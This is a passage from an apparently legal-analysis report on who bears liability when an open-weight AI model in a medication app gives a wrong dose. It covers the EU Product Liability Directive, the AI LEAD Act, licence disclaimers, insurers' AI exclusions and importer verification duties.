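Some countries will be late. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds his own software, found on 4 December that Austria still had only a ministry draft. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, but its proposed start date is 1 January 2027, according to the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the old national law still applies in a country that misses the deadline. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. But if it clearly does not treat software as a product, the user of a medication app may have no strict-liability claim until the new law takes effect.

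### Open-weight models and the exclusion for free software

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 14, posting such software on an open repository does not normally count as supplying it on the market. A laboratory that publishes weights on Hugging Face would like to rely on these provisions, but it faces two difficulties.

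The first question is whether the model is free and open-source software. The recital describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can use, modify and redistribute. Many laboratories publish weights without the training code or data, and some of their licences restrict who may use the model or for what. A student's model under a permissive licence probably qualifies, but a model whose licence bars certain businesses or uses may not.

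The laboratory must also show that it was acting outside a commercial activity. Under the recital, charging a price is commercial, and so is collecting personal data for most purposes. Free supply can also be commercial, as when products are supplied in a sponsoring campaign (recital 26). A laboratory that gives away its model weights to attract customers to its paid service therefore seems to be acting commercially.

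By comparison, recital 18 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by Prighter, treats free components meant for other companies' products as commercial only if their original manufacturer monetises them. A laboratory could argue that it earns nothing from the weights, while a claimant could reply that the laboratory sells access to the same model. Januschewsky thinks that a free tool on a company's website falls outside the exclusion because the business context matters more than the price, but he is not certain.

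The exclusion protects the laboratory but not the company that builds on its model. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that puts free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, while the software's own manufacturer is not. For an injured user, the result resembles that of the AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule, since only the deployer is left to sue. But here the laboratory is exempt because it supplied the software non-commercially, and it would be exempt even if it had an office in the EU and could pay damages.

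A European model-serving platform that charges others for access to free weights probably cannot rely on the exclusion, because Recital 14 says the directive should apply when someone supplies free software for a price. If the laboratory never supplied the model commercially in Europe, the platform may be the first to do so, which would make it the importer. If the laboratory did supply it commercially there, the platform is more likely a distributor and could avoid liability by naming a responsible party in the Union.

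### The dosing example in Europe

Suppose the 40-person company is in Hamburg, launches its app in January 2027 and uses the Chinese laboratory's weights unmodified. A user follows the app's incorrect dosing advice and suffers a €2 million loss. The company is the manufacturer because it developed the app and put its name on it. The model is a component that the company itself built into the app, and if the model is defective, the company owes the full €2 million.

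The company's liability does not depend on where the laboratory is. The company would owe the same if the weights came from a pseudonymous uploader, or if the laboratory were solvent and in court. A laboratory in court might also be liable, as the component's manufacturer. However, Article 11 exempts a component manufacturer if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product, and the laboratory could argue that the app's design was at fault because the company wrote the model's instructions.

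The company cannot reduce what it owes the user by proving that the laboratory was 80% responsible. Article 13 rules out reductions for a third party's contribution, which the Vermont and Illinois bills would allow. Under Article 13, the user's own carelessness can still lower the award. Article 15 prevents the company from excluding its liability in the app's terms of use.

The company's best argument is that the app gave the user information, which is not a product under recital 13. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held under the 1985 directive that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not part of the printed paper's own characteristics.

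The medication app can be distinguished from the newspaper because it calculates a dose from a user's details, while the newspaper printed the same advice for everyone. Under the recital, software can cause damage "through its execution", but content such as media files and e-books is excluded. A court could still treat a chatbot that answers general questions about drugs more like the newspaper. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to work out when software errors give rise to claims.

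Liability also depends on the type of loss. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data, but not purely financial losses. AI agents carry out tasks for their users. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells one under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses.

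### Getting evidence and proving the defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Unlike many American claimants, the user does not have to propose a better design. A warning to check every dose with a doctor would count in the company's favour, but according to recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

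The user still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But under Article 9, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the user has shown that the claim is plausible. The company might have to hand over its instructions to the model, its test results and its records of the conversation. According to Recital 42, it can also be required to create new documents by compiling information it holds.

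The disclosure order covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. A claimant therefore cannot obtain the laboratory's training records under the directive unless the laboratory is also a defendant.

Article 10 partly makes up for this by telling courts to presume a defect in four situations:

- The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
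- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury while someone was using the product in a foreseeable way. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle.
- Proving the defect is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the user shows that a defect is likely.

The second situation could decide the case, because software that calculates doses for patients is generally a medical device under EU law and has to meet safety requirements before it goes on sale. If the company did not meet them because it thought of its app as a chatbot, the user could ask the court to presume a defect.

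The fourth was written partly with AI in mind. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the complex technologies a court should consider, and says that claimants need not explain how an AI system's features make their case hard to prove. As under the AI LEAD Act, the user could test the same weights for dangerous doses. The court could presume a defect if it accepted that one was likely, and a similar presumption exists for the causal link.

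The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need evidence that the model is safe. Recital 48 justifies the fourth presumption on the ground that the manufacturer has better information, but the Hamburg company knows hardly more about the model than the user does.

Some countries may make the fourth presumption easier to obtain. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts require claimants to face difficulties, but not "excessive" ones. Reed Smith doubts that the directive lets countries change this threshold, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

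### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence in Article 11, a company escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. The relevant period can extend past the launch for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. The Hamburg company controls its app because it can update it.

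The company could argue that nobody can test a language model on every question, so nobody could have found this particular mistake. That argument will probably fail if the defect is a general tendency to get doses wrong, because anyone could have downloaded the weights and tested for it. Recital 32 also says a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The defence would have a better chance if the pseudonymous uploader had hidden a trigger in the weights that no known test could reveal.

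Some countries also exclude or limit the defence. Finland has never allowed it and does not plan to. Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products, according to Reed Smith. Jones Day expects these differences to encourage forum shopping, in which claimants choose the country with the most favourable rules.

### When changing a model makes a company its manufacturer

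Article 8(2) treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety rules define "substantial" for some products. For the rest, a modification is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

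The Hamburg company is already liable as the manufacturer of its app, so this rule matters more for someone who fine-tunes a model and sells the model itself. Retraining a general model to speak Bavarian dialect probably does not change its risks, but removing its refusals to give dangerous medical advice probably does, even if the training takes only an afternoon.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning happens outside the laboratory's control. Article 4 puts a modification within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence authorises modification in general terms. Read literally, Article 4 could make a commercial laboratory responsible for every change that strangers make to its weights. Recital 18 suggests a narrower reading for components, under which merely making it technically possible to connect one is not consent. A court could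 apply the same idea to fine-tuning, but a licence that expressly permits changes does more than make them technically possible.

A company that has modified a model can avoid liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. A company that fits new brakes to a used bicycle can prove this fairly easily if the defect is a crack in the old frame. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the company would probably have to show that the original model produced the same error.

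### Companies that use a model internally

Suppose a clinic in Lyon downloads the Chinese laboratory's weights to check prescriptions, and the model misses an overdose. The clinic is not an importer, because an importer has to place a product on the Union market, which means supplying it to others, and the clinic only uses the model internally. The 1985 directive explicitly limited importer liability to those who imported products for sale, hire, leasing or another form of distribution.

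The clinic might still be a manufacturer. The new definition includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use", and putting a product into service is enough for liability. Whether the clinic is covered depends on how much it has built:

| What the clinic does | Its position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Runs unmodified weights with standard software | Probably neither importer nor manufacturer |
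| Builds its own prescription checker around the model | Probably the manufacturer of the checker |
| Substantially modifies the model and puts it into service | Manufacturer of the modified model, if the change was outside the laboratory's control |
| Supplies the model to other clinics | A manufacturer, importer or distributor, depending on what it supplies and whether it was the first to do so |

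Two hospital cases under the 1985 directive support the same conclusion. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid that another hospital under the same public authority had made. The Court of Justice held that the directive applied even though the fluid had never been on sale. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a defective heated mattress burned a patient during surgery in France. The directive did not cover the hospital's liability because the hospital had not made the mattress, but France could still hold it strictly liable under national law.

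A clinic that writes its own prescription checker resembles the Danish hospital, while one that runs someone else's finished software resembles the French one. Many businesses fall between the two. They have written a page of instructions for a model and connected it to their files, and no court has decided whether that counts as developing a product. Public funding would not exempt the clinic, because recital 26 covers products made for publicly financed services.

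Januschewsky thinks that a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer by doing so, which fits *Dutrueux*. He also reasons that he does not place the tools he builds for himself on the market. This is true, but a business that uses such a tool in its work may still be putting it into service.

If the clinic is neither importer nor manufacturer, the patient has to rely on national law, which often means proving that the clinic was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for AI liability rules.

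### The older rule for suppliers who cannot name the producer

The distributor rule has existed in Europe since 1985. Under Article 3(3) of the old directive, if nobody could identify the producer, each supplier counted as the producer unless it named the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. For imported goods, naming a foreign producer was not enough if the product did not identify the importer. The new directive changes the deadline from "a reasonable time" to one month.

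Britain adopted the rule in section 2(3) of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is still in force. A supplier is liable if the injured person asks it to identify the producer or importer and it fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a reasonable period. The person must ask within a reasonable period after the damage, at a time when identifying the producer and importer is not reasonably practicable. But the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", so it is doubtful that it covers a downloaded app. Northern Ireland is due to implement the new directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, according to Faegre Drinker, but had made little progress by June.

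Denmark had gone further and made suppliers liable for producers in general. Two customers of Bilka, a Danish supermarket chain, got salmonella from eggs. A Danish court ordered Bilka to compensate them and ordered Skov, the egg producer, to reimburse Bilka. In *Skov v. Bilka* (2006), the Court of Justice held that a country could not impose the producer's strict liability on a supplier beyond the cases in Article 3(3), but could make a supplier liable for the producer's fault.

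The Court accepted that suing a shop would be simpler for victims. But it reasoned that every supplier would then need insurance, which would make products more expensive, and that each would pass the claim back up the chain to the producer. It added that most suppliers resell goods as they bought them, so only the producer can influence their quality. California's Supreme Court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about retailers' influence in *Vandermark*.

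The Court's reasoning would help a company that only resells access to an unmodified model, but it would help the medication company much less, because that company built its own app around the model.

Denmark is again testing the limits of the rule by proposing to keep a system in which a distributor must prove that it was not at fault once the victim has proved a defect, damage and a causal link. Reed Smith reports that Denmark relies on Article 2(4)(b), which preserves national claims based on something other than a product's defectiveness. This is close to the distinction in *Skov v. Bilka*, although a distributor that could not prove it took care would still have to pay.

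The rule gives suppliers a reason to keep records. A European platform that sells access to a pseudonymous uploader's model as a distributor has a month to answer when an injured user asks who supplied the model. The directive does not specify whether an account name would be enough, but a court would probably not accept that a username identifies a party the user can sue.

### Models whose developers have excluded Europe

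Some developers try to keep their models out of Europe. The licences for several Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent, for example, do not cover the European Union, Britain or South Korea. A European company can usually still download the files.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before they cause harm, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally its developer. Under guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats another company as the model's provider if that company builds the model into a system and places the system on the Union market, even though the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the Union, including in other companies' systems.

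If the laboratory's licence excluded Europe, the Hamburg company might therefore have to document how the laboratory trained the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It probably could not do all of this without the laboratory's help. It also could not easily rely on the AI Act's partial exemption for open-source models, because a licence that excludes Europe is not a free and open-source licence. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

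The company is liable for an injury under the product directive because it made the app. Becoming the provider of a model would not be enough by itself. But the licence could remove the model's developer as a defendant, because Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. A user might also argue that the missing documents breach a mandatory safety requirement and trigger the presumption of defect. The company would reply that the requirement to document training data and copyright is not meant to prevent overdoses.

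The guidelines also cover companies that modify a model. As a rough test, a company becomes a provider if its additional training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Few deployers would come near that threshold. The product directive's test instead depends on how a change affects risk, much as Hacker and colleagues propose for the AI Act. A company that uses little computing power to strip out a model's safety training could therefore be liable as the model's manufacturer without having any of a provider's duties.

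## Who bears the loss after the deployer pays

A deployer that compensates an injured user can try to recover the money from the developer, from the company hosting the model, or from its own insurer. The user sued the deployer because nobody could make the developer pay, so the claim against the developer is usually the weakest of the three.

### Claiming the money back from the developer

Section 302(d) of the AI LEAD Act entitles a deployer held liable in a developer's place to reimbursement from the developer. But if a court has found that it lacks jurisdiction over the Chinese laboratory in the dosing example, the medication company cannot sue the laboratory for reimbursement in that court either.

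A deployer can seek reimbursement from an insolvent developer, but the developer has little money to pay. If the deployer shares the developer's liability, an American bankruptcy court disallows the reimbursement claim while it is contingent, which generally means until the deployer has paid the victim. After that, the deployer ranks with the other unsecured creditors. If they receive five cents on the dollar, a deployer that paid the victim $2 million recovers $100,000.

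The right to reimbursement still has value in a few situations:

- **The developer has assets at home.** The company can sue the laboratory in China, where it would not need a Chinese court to recognise an American judgment. China's Civil Code lets a seller that has compensated a victim recover from the manufacturer that caused the defect. It is unclear whether a Chinese court would treat free weights as a product, and the company might have to prove the defect again.
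- **Someone buys the developer.** A buyer that merges with the laboratory normally takes on its debts. A buyer that acquires only the model and hires the staff usually does not.
- **A parent company owns the model.** Parents do not ordinarily owe their subsidiaries' debts, but the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns" the system. The company should look for such a parent before judgment, because a solvent parent in court as a developer could get the company dismissed.
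- **An anonymous developer turns out to be rich.** OpenRouter's Quasar Alpha turned out to be OpenAI's. A deployer that had paid for an injury caused by that model would suddenly have had a claim worth pursuing.

### What comes with open weights

The laboratory's licence gives it another defence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, published with the weights on its *Kimi-K3* page, disclaims any warranty for the software and "any output and results therefrom", and excludes liability for any claim "in contract, tort or otherwise". These terms do not bind the injured user, who never accepted the licence, but the laboratory could use them against a deployer seeking reimbursement.

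In the licence for the earlier Kimi K2, which was the MIT licence with one addition, Moonshot AI disclaimed warranties for the software but did not mention its output. DeepSeek, another large Chinese developer, has released models such as R1 under the MIT licence. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains similar disclaimers. The Apache licence also requires a company that offers its customers a warranty to protect the model's contributors against resulting claims.

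Large hosting businesses have a chance to negotiate with Moonshot. The K3 licence requires a business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it offers "Model as a Service" and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Such a host could ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses from certain claims, though the licence does not require Moonshot to give one. The medication company needs no agreement, because the definition of "Model as a Service" excludes products that only embed the model in specific features.

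### What comes with the developer's paid service

A deployer that pays for access has a contract, but not necessarily better protection. In its platform terms, DeepSeek (2025) calls its service "neutral, basic model technology" and makes app providers legally responsible for what they build. It caps its total payments at the fees the customer used in the past twelve months. If the medication company had used $6,000 of service that year, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $2 million under the contract.

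The company may also have to pay DeepSeek, because the contract requires app providers to cover DeepSeek's losses from third-party claims that arise from their breach of the terms. DeepSeek's general terms of use (2026), which apply alongside the platform terms, require human review when output is used for medical decisions about people. An app that sends dosages straight to users would probably breach that requirement.

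Chinese law governs the contract with DeepSeek, and if negotiation fails, either side may sue in the courts of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its registered office. An American customer can therefore sue close to the developer's assets, but only for a very small sum.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* warns that output is no substitute for professional medical advice. The K3 weights licence contains no such warning, so a company that downloads the model may never see it.

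### Cloud hosts that offer the same models

American cloud companies run many of these models for their customers. These companies are easy to sue and can pay, so a deployer might hope to recover its losses from them.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Qwen models through its Bedrock service, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* classifies them as "Third-Party Content" and attaches additional terms. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, AWS's indemnity for generative AI covers intellectual property claims over the output of a defined group of services. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists the three services AWS added to this group in August 2026, all of which are AWS's own products. This indemnity would not help the medication company even if it had used one of Amazon's own models, because a claim over a wrong dose is not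 an intellectual property claim.

Microsoft also hosts Chinese models. Microsoft (2026) announced Kimi K2.5 on its Foundry platform in February. SAMexpert, which advises on software licensing, reports that DeepSeek models on Azure come under the MIT licence. A customer using them therefore gets the same disclaimer as someone who downloaded the weights. For Meta's Llama models, Microsoft requires the customer to indemnify Meta. NVIDIA states on its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page that it neither owns nor developed the model.

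A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a 40-person company probably cannot. The AI LEAD Act also does not give the company a right of reimbursement against the host, because section 302(d) covers only the developer. The company would have to rely on state law to make the host share the cost.

### Whether section 201 voids the disclaimers

Under Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act, a developer's contract with a deployer may not waive any right, "proscribe" any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability under the Act or state law for harm the system causes. Courts could not enforce a term that does any of these.

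It has become harder for a laboratory to argue that an open licence is not a contract if the deployer paid nothing and signed nothing. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal judge in California let a software company sue for breach of contract over an open-source licence that the defendant had allegedly accepted by using the code. The argument may not matter, because section 201(b) sets the same limits for "terms and conditions relevant to a covered product", and a licence published with the weights easily fits that description.

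The next dispute would be over whether the disclaimer waives the deployer's right to reimbursement or only limits the laboratory's liability. If it is a waiver, section 201 voids it, because the ban on waivers has no exception for reasonable ones. If it only limits liability, the laboratory can argue that a complete exclusion is reasonable for something it gave away. The deployer has the better argument, because the licence excludes every claim and so would leave no right to reimbursement.

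The rule on forums may do less than the sponsors intended, because "proscribe" means forbid, and DeepSeek's terms give each side a right to sue in Hangzhou without expressly ruling out other courts. The section also does not mention clauses that make a deployer reimburse the developer, which the Future of Life Institute's model bill bans outright. A deployer would have to argue that such a clause indirectly limits the developer's liability.

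Even on the broadest reading, section 201 helps mainly in American courts. A Chinese court applying Chinese law to DeepSeek's terms would have little reason to follow it. If the laboratory is out of reach in the United States, it may never need the defence that section 201 removes.

### Recourse under the European directive

When several parties are liable for the same damage, the European Union directive makes them jointly and severally liable. Under Article 14, a company that has compensated the victim can seek recovery from the other liable parties, in accordance with national law.

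The Hamburg company that pays €2 million for a wrong dose could therefore seek the money from the Chinese laboratory as the maker of a defective component. Suing and collecting abroad would be difficult, however, and the company would have no claim under Article 14 if the exclusion for non-commercial free software protected the laboratory.

The company has a better chance of being reimbursed if it obtained the model through a European hosting platform that counts as the model's importer, because it could sue that platform at home.

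Article 12(2) lets small software makers avoid recourse. A manufacturer that builds software into its product cannot recover from the software's maker if two conditions hold:

- The maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. Under EU rules, that means fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million.
- The manufacturer agreed by contract to waive its right of recourse.

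The size test counts partner and linked companies, so a large group cannot qualify by releasing its models through a tiny subsidiary. A two-person start-up could qualify, but it is unclear whether a general "as is" licence is specific enough to waive recourse. The start-up would be safer with a clause that expressly waives it.

For larger developers, the directive neither expressly allows nor bans such waivers. Article 15 protects only the injured person from exclusions of liability. A deployer could argue that an exception for small firms would be pointless if every developer could obtain a waiver, while the developer would reply that Article 14 leaves recourse to national law. The answer may vary by country. German courts, for example, review standard terms even between businesses and often strike down blanket exclusions.

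### Insurers are excluding AI

One argument for making deployers pay is that they can buy insurance. In 2026 that became harder to assume.

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they might cover an AI injury because nothing excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy language, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Another, CG 35 08, excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

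Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the exclusions extend. If the medication company had used a model only to translate a label, a court might have to decide whether an injury arose out of AI. In the dosing example, the model itself produced the wrong dose, so there would be little to dispute. Showing that the laboratory was entirely at fault would not help the company, because the exclusion depends on the connection to AI, regardless of fault.

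Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from zero a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

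These figures count regulatory filings, and a filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion. Nobody has published how many policies contain one. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

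Insurers find this risk hard to price. Lyons notes that they have little loss history and that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once. Open-weight models could make this worse, because hundreds of unrelated companies may run the same file with the same fault. McMullin says that most AI lawsuits so far have involved issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so insurers can learn little from them about the cost of a medical injury.

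### Specialised cover and the origin of the model

Technology errors-and-omissions insurance may fill part of the gap. According to the law firm Fenwick, it could cover liability for software failures. But such policies commonly exclude bodily injury, because insurers expect general liability policies to cover it. A software company can therefore hold both kinds of policy and still have no cover for an injury caused by a wrong dose. Berkley has also written an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions policies.

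A few insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla, sell cover specifically for AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes a policy from Testudo, a start-up working through the Lloyd's of London market. The policy covers injuries from relying on AI output, but at its planned launch in late 2025, Testudo did not intend to insure vendors that sell AI products as a service or customise a general model for a specific application. The medication company does the first and arguably the second. A clinic that only uses a vendor's system would fit the policy better.

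Trades Coverage found no replacement from an "admitted" insurer, one that a state has licensed and whose customers a state fund usually protects if the insurer fails. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally has an interest in the subject because her company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI.

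Little public evidence suggests that insurers charge more for models from particular countries. ISO defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. This definition covers Californian and Chinese models alike, whether or not their weights are open.

The stand-in rule would give insurers a reason to ask where a model came from. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over its customer's rights against anyone else responsible, a process called subrogation. Those rights might be worth something against a solvent American developer, but if the developer cannot be sued, the insurer would expect to bear the whole loss and could charge a higher premium.

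### The dosing example with $500,000 in assets

Suppose the medication company has $500,000 in assets and a court orders it to pay the user $2 million as the laboratory's stand-in. Who bears the loss depends mostly on the company's insurance:

| Company's insurance | Insurer pays | Company pays | User's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a policy that excludes AI | Nothing | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
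| $1 million of cover for this injury | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $2 million of cover for this injury | $2 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The first row overstates what the user would recover because it leaves out legal costs. A general liability insurer normally pays for the company's defence as well as the award, but if an exclusion clearly applies, it owes neither. A company that spends $200,000 on lawyers and experts has $300,000 left for the user. Secured lenders are paid first, and software and office equipment may sell for far less than their value in the accounts. Shareholders ordinarily owe nothing beyond what they invested.

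The user may not keep everything the company pays, because a health insurer that covered the user's treatment can often claim part of the award. The European directive also lets an insurer that has taken over the victim's rights bring the claim itself.

The company would probably go bankrupt, and its claim against the laboratory would pass to the trustee who collects its assets for creditors. Section 302(d) gives this claim to a deployer that is "held liable", so the trustee could argue that it is worth the full $2 million even though the company paid much less. Few trustees would spend a small estate's money on a lawsuit in China. The user, as the largest creditor, could offer to take over the claim, but would then have to pursue the laboratory there.

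## What the law already asks importers to check

A deployer that will struggle to recover what it pays out for an injury has good reason to check a model before using it. Importers have the same problem with foreign factories, and for food and many consumer goods the law requires them to check. An importer can satisfy these duties by carrying out the required checks, but a deployer cannot satisfy fallback liability that way. A food importer that properly verifies its supplier has complied with the rule even if a customer later falls ill, although it may still owe damages under other laws.

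### Food from foreign suppliers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot regularly inspect every spice mill in India, so its Foreign Supplier Verification Program, which began to apply in May 2017, requires most food importers to verify their suppliers themselves. The importer is normally the American business that owns or receives the food. If there isn't one, the foreign owner's American representative must agree in writing to take on the role, so FDA always has someone in the United States it can hold responsible.

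FDA's *Final Rule on Foreign Supplier Verification Programs (FSVP) Key Requirements* describes what the importer must do:

1. Identify the known or foreseeable hazards in the food, such as parasites, pesticide residues or glass, and assess how likely and how severe each one is. This includes hazards that somebody introduces to save money, for example by substituting a cheaper ingredient.
2. Evaluate the supplier's safety procedures, its compliance with FDA rules and how well it fixed earlier problems, then decide whether to approve it.
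3. Verify that the supplier controls the hazards, by auditing the site, testing samples or reviewing safety records. If a hazard could kill or seriously harm someone, the importer generally needs an audit every year, unless it documents why another method is adequate.
4. Act promptly if the supplier falls short, which can mean buying elsewhere until it has fixed the problem.
5. Keep records of this work, generally for at least two years, and repeat the evaluation every three years or when new information emerges.

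An importer needs a separate verification program for each food from each supplier. It can rely on an outside auditor if it reviews the auditor's documents, but it cannot let the supplier verify itself. Very small importers, with roughly $1 million or less in annual sales of human food, can rely on written assurances from their suppliers instead.

Food importers already have a safety standard to check suppliers against. According to Food Safety News' *FDA tells what it knows about the Foreign Supplier Verification Program* (2023), foreign suppliers must protect public health at least as well as FDA's rules for farms and food factories require. FDA also modelled the program on the safety plans those factories already had to follow (FDA, 2015).

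There is little public evidence on whether the program has made food safer. Compliance has been patchy, and inspectors have often cited importers for having no program at all. In 2023, cinnamon applesauce from Ecuador poisoned hundreds of American children with lead. FDA suspected that someone had adulterated the cinnamon to make money, a kind of hazard importers are supposed to consider. The contamination happened before the cinnamon reached the company that made the applesauce. A deployer could face a similar problem if it checks a model's uploader but not the earlier model the uploader started from.

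### Safety certificates for consumer goods

Importers of toys, bicycles, lighters and many other goods must certify that their products meet the safety rules enforced by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The statute defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who imports a product, and CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance* (2025) makes the importer responsible for certifying foreign goods. The certificate lists the applicable rules, when and where the product was made and tested, and who keeps the test records. Children's products must be tested by a laboratory whose accreditation CPSC accepts. For other products, the importer can test each item or use a "reasonable testing program".

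CPSC used to collect certificates only after it had selected a shipment for inspection. Since 8 July 2026, importers have had to file the certificate information electronically with customs before the goods enter the country. The requirement covers products such as e-bikes, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *CPSC introduces program for importers requiring certificates of compliance* (2026). For goods that enter through foreign trade zones, which are special customs areas, the requirement starts on 8 January 2027. CPSC's software uses the information to score the risk of each shipment. A customs broker or laboratory can file on the importer's behalf, but the importer remains legally responsible for the contents.

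CPSC's *eFiling Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency does not currently intend to have shipments refused just because the electronic filing is missing. CPSC can still ask customs to seize products that break the rules.

The best evidence on these certificates comes from CPSC's *eFiling Certificate of Compliance Study Assessment* (2018). Over five months, staff examined 843 import entries containing pacifiers, baby clothes, bicycles, toys or lighters, and found safety violations in 75. An entry was five times as likely to have a violation if the importer never supplied a certificate, and three times as likely if the importer took more than 24 hours to supply one.

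The study did not count missing paperwork as a violation, so the result is not circular. But CPSC had already selected these shipments for inspection, and careful importers probably keep better records and buy safer goods. The study supports using certificates to find dangerous shipments, but it does not establish that requiring certificates made products safer.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the test behind it. The study found higher violation rates among products tested by certain laboratories. EconoTimes' *CPSC Casts Counterfeit Safety Marks as a Trade Fraud Risk* (2026) reports that the agency is now concerned about fake safety marks as well.

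An importer must certify a product only if a CPSC safety rule covers it. No such rule covers language models, so a company that imported one would have nothing to certify. Components that an American company will build into something else are also exempt, so even if CPSC wrote a rule for AI apps, the certificate would probably cover the finished app rather than the model inside it.

### Importers' duties in Europe

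The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), comes closer to covering AI. Since December 2024, it has applied to consumer products whose risks aren't covered by more specific EU law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret these products to include apps and software, "including for example chatbots". As a medical device, the dosing app would generally fall under separate rules.

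Suppose instead that a Hamburg company sells parents a storytelling chatbot under the name of the Chinese company that made it. The Hamburg company is the importer. Apart from any liability for damages, it has duties under Article 11. Before selling the chatbot, it must make sure that the chatbot is safe, that the manufacturer has analysed the risks and written technical documentation, and that the chatbot carries the manufacturer's name and address. If it has reason to believe that any of these requirements is not met, it must not sell the chatbot. It must also keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

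If the chatbot turns out to be dangerous after it goes on sale, the importer must inform the manufacturer, consumers and the authorities. The importer must also make sure the manufacturer corrects the problem, or correct it themselves if the manufacturer does nothing.

These rules keep anonymous manufacturers off the market, at least in theory, because an importer cannot supply the name and address of someone it cannot identify. They do less to keep out products built on anonymous models. If the Hamburg company builds its own chatbot on a pseudonymous uploader's weights and sells it under its own name, the company is the manufacturer and must analyse the risks itself. For six years after receiving the embedded software, it must be able to tell the authorities who supplied it, but the regulation does not require the uploader to write any documentation.

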